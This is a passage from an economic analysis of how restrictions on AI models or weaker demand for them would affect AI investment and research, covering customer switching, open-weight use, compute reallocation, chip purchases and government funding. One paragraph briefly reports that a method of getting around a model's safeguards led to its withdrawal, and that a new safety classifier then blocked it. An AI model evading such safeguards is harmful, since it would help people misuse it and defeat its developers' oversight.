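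Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the withdrawal, and raised a record sum. We can't infer from this what would have happened if its models had still been unavailable. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and even before it ended, FutureSearch put the chance that a model of this class would be available in May 2027 at 85%. OpenAI could not take full advantage of the withdrawal because its own newest model was under some kind of restriction in early July, according to Evans (2026). Funding evidently survived a brief loss of one company's newest models, which is very different from a two-year restriction on every leading model.

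### Switching to rivals and open-weight models

The best-supported reason to expect a small effect on development is that customers can take their money to another AI company. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another company. If one model becomes less useful, these businesses often already have an alternative.

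Customers don't always leave when service is unreliable. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes frequent outages at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when the company was gaining customers quickly. Its better models evidently made up for the outages.

Open-weight models are a less common alternative. Ramp estimates their use from payments to platforms that offer access to many models. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI were paying for such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI. So far, they seem to use open-weight models in addition to the leading closed ones, not as a replacement.

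Businesses can also save money without changing supplier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some now make a cheaper model the default for all employees. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, mostly because businesses moved to cheaper models from the same American developers.

The effect on development depends on where customers go. If a business moves $100 of spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, the industry still receives $100. If it moves the same work to an open-weight model that costs 87% less, the industry receives only $13, and much of that may go to a hosting company that does no AI research.

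### Moving computing power to research

Losing customers could speed up an AI developer's research at first, because the developer may move the freed computing power to research. Suppose it uses 60% of its computing power for customers and 40% for research. If customer demand falls by 10%, serving customers takes only 54% of the total, which frees 6%. Moving that to research raises research's share from 40% to 46%, giving researchers 15% more computing power.

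The gain lasts only until lower revenue reduces purchases of new chips. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and plans to have 220,000 in a year, 484,000 in two years and about 1,065,000 in three. Suppose also that demand stays 10% below plan and the developer buys 10% fewer new chips than planned each year.

| Time after the fall in demand | Chips planned for research | Chips available for research | Difference |
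|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 40,000 | 46,000 | +15% |
| 1 year | 88,000 | 89,200 | +1% |
| 2 years | 193,600 | 184,200 | −5% |
| 3 years | 425,900 | 393,300 | −8% |

Research stays ahead of plan for a little over a year, then falls behind. The result depends heavily on how investors react. If they were alarmed and the developer could buy only 80% of its planned chips, research would already be 12% below plan after one year.

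The gain would also be smaller at a developer that already uses most of its computing power for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. (The $9.7 billion that Kahn reports for research computing and infrastructure exceeds this total, so it probably includes other costs.) If 30% of a developer's compute serves customers, a 10% fall in demand raises research compute by only about 4%.

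Anthropic would have good reasons to give researchers the spare capacity. It must pay much of the cost of its computing contracts whether or not customers use the chips. According to Forlini, its software also assigns different kinds of work to different chips across several cloud companies, which should make it easier to move capacity from customers to research.

But if demand fell, Anthropic could also save money by renting less computing power. It has been buying extra capacity at short notice, which its prospectus says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period. Anthropic could give up some of this capacity without cutting its research compute. No developer has reported moving chips to research because it lost customers, so this offset is plausible but untested.

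The number of chips freed by a fall in demand also depends on its cause. If a tax leads customers to buy 10% fewer tokens, that frees the chips that would have produced them. If the AI becomes less reliable, customers may run it several times for each task, so a 10% loss of useful output may free hardly any chips.

### Cheaper chips and staff for other developers

If one developer has to cut back, others can hire its staff and rent its computing power. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a crash, survivors such as Google could choose from failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data centres. They think annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion would be enough for at least one company to keep training much larger models until 2030.

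Computing power already moves between competitors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029, according to Forlini. Ramp found that 4% of US businesses paid xAI in July 2026, while 43.5% paid Anthropic. So chips owned by a company with few AI customers remain in use for AI because a competitor with many customers is renting them.

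This would help much less in a general slump, when few companies would want the extra chips. Existing chips would become cheaper, so some researchers could run more experiments on the same budget. But chip makers would have less reason to build new factories, which would eventually leave everyone with less computing power. There is no sign of a surplus yet, since rents for older chips were still rising in autumn 2026.

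### Repairing the damage

Companies may respond to a loss of usefulness by working harder to restore it. While Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic developed a new safety classifier, a program that checks for attempts to misuse the model. FutureSearch reports that the classifier blocked the method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale with this classifier within three weeks.

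This is good evidence that a company will quickly fix a specific fault that keeps an expensive product off the market. It is weaker evidence that total investment would rise, because Anthropic may have moved staff from other projects. Some problems are also harder to fix. If customers stopped trusting AI because it made subtle mistakes in long tasks, developers might spend much more on reliability research, or decide that the problem was too difficult and invest elsewhere.

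### Keeping AI for research

AI that disappoints customers could still be valuable to its developer if it speeds up AI research. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this has a strong reason to keep investing while sales are weak.

There is evidence that AI already helps with research, but this help can't replace revenue from customers for long. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, while its cash, short-term investments and available credit totaled $146.6 billion at the end of September. If AI invents a better training method, the method helps fund these commitments only once it leads to a product that customers buy, or once investors believe it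 will.

### Government money

The idea that governments would replace lost private spending for strategic reasons is still mostly conjecture. The withdrawal in June also shows that a government might want its country to lead in AI and still stop a company from selling its best models.

Restrictions in one country could encourage spending in another. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries after the order against Anthropic, although Europe had no real alternative. A government that didn't want to depend on American decisions might pay to develop one. Much of that money would be spent repeating work the leading companies had already done, so it would offset only part of a loss of frontier investment.

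### Spending that comes back later

Investors who postpone spending may make up for it by spending more later. Christiano expected this to cancel most of the delay from keeping AI less useful, but nobody has observed it in AI investment as a whole. The best argument for expecting it is that later chips are better.

Suppose a developer postpones a $10 billion chip purchase for a year, and the chips available by then do 30% more work for the same price. Two years after the original purchase date, the original chips would have done two years of work, and the later chips the equivalent of 1.3 years. The later chips catch up after about 4.3 years, because they have then run for 3.3 years at 1.3 times the speed. At that point the delay has not reduced the total computing work done, although the developer's researchers had to wait for their results.

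A long slump would probably also slow the improvement of chips, which changes the calculation. If the postponed $10 billion buys chips that are only 10% better, they would need 11 years to catch up with the chips the money would have bought earlier, and most developers would have replaced them long before then.
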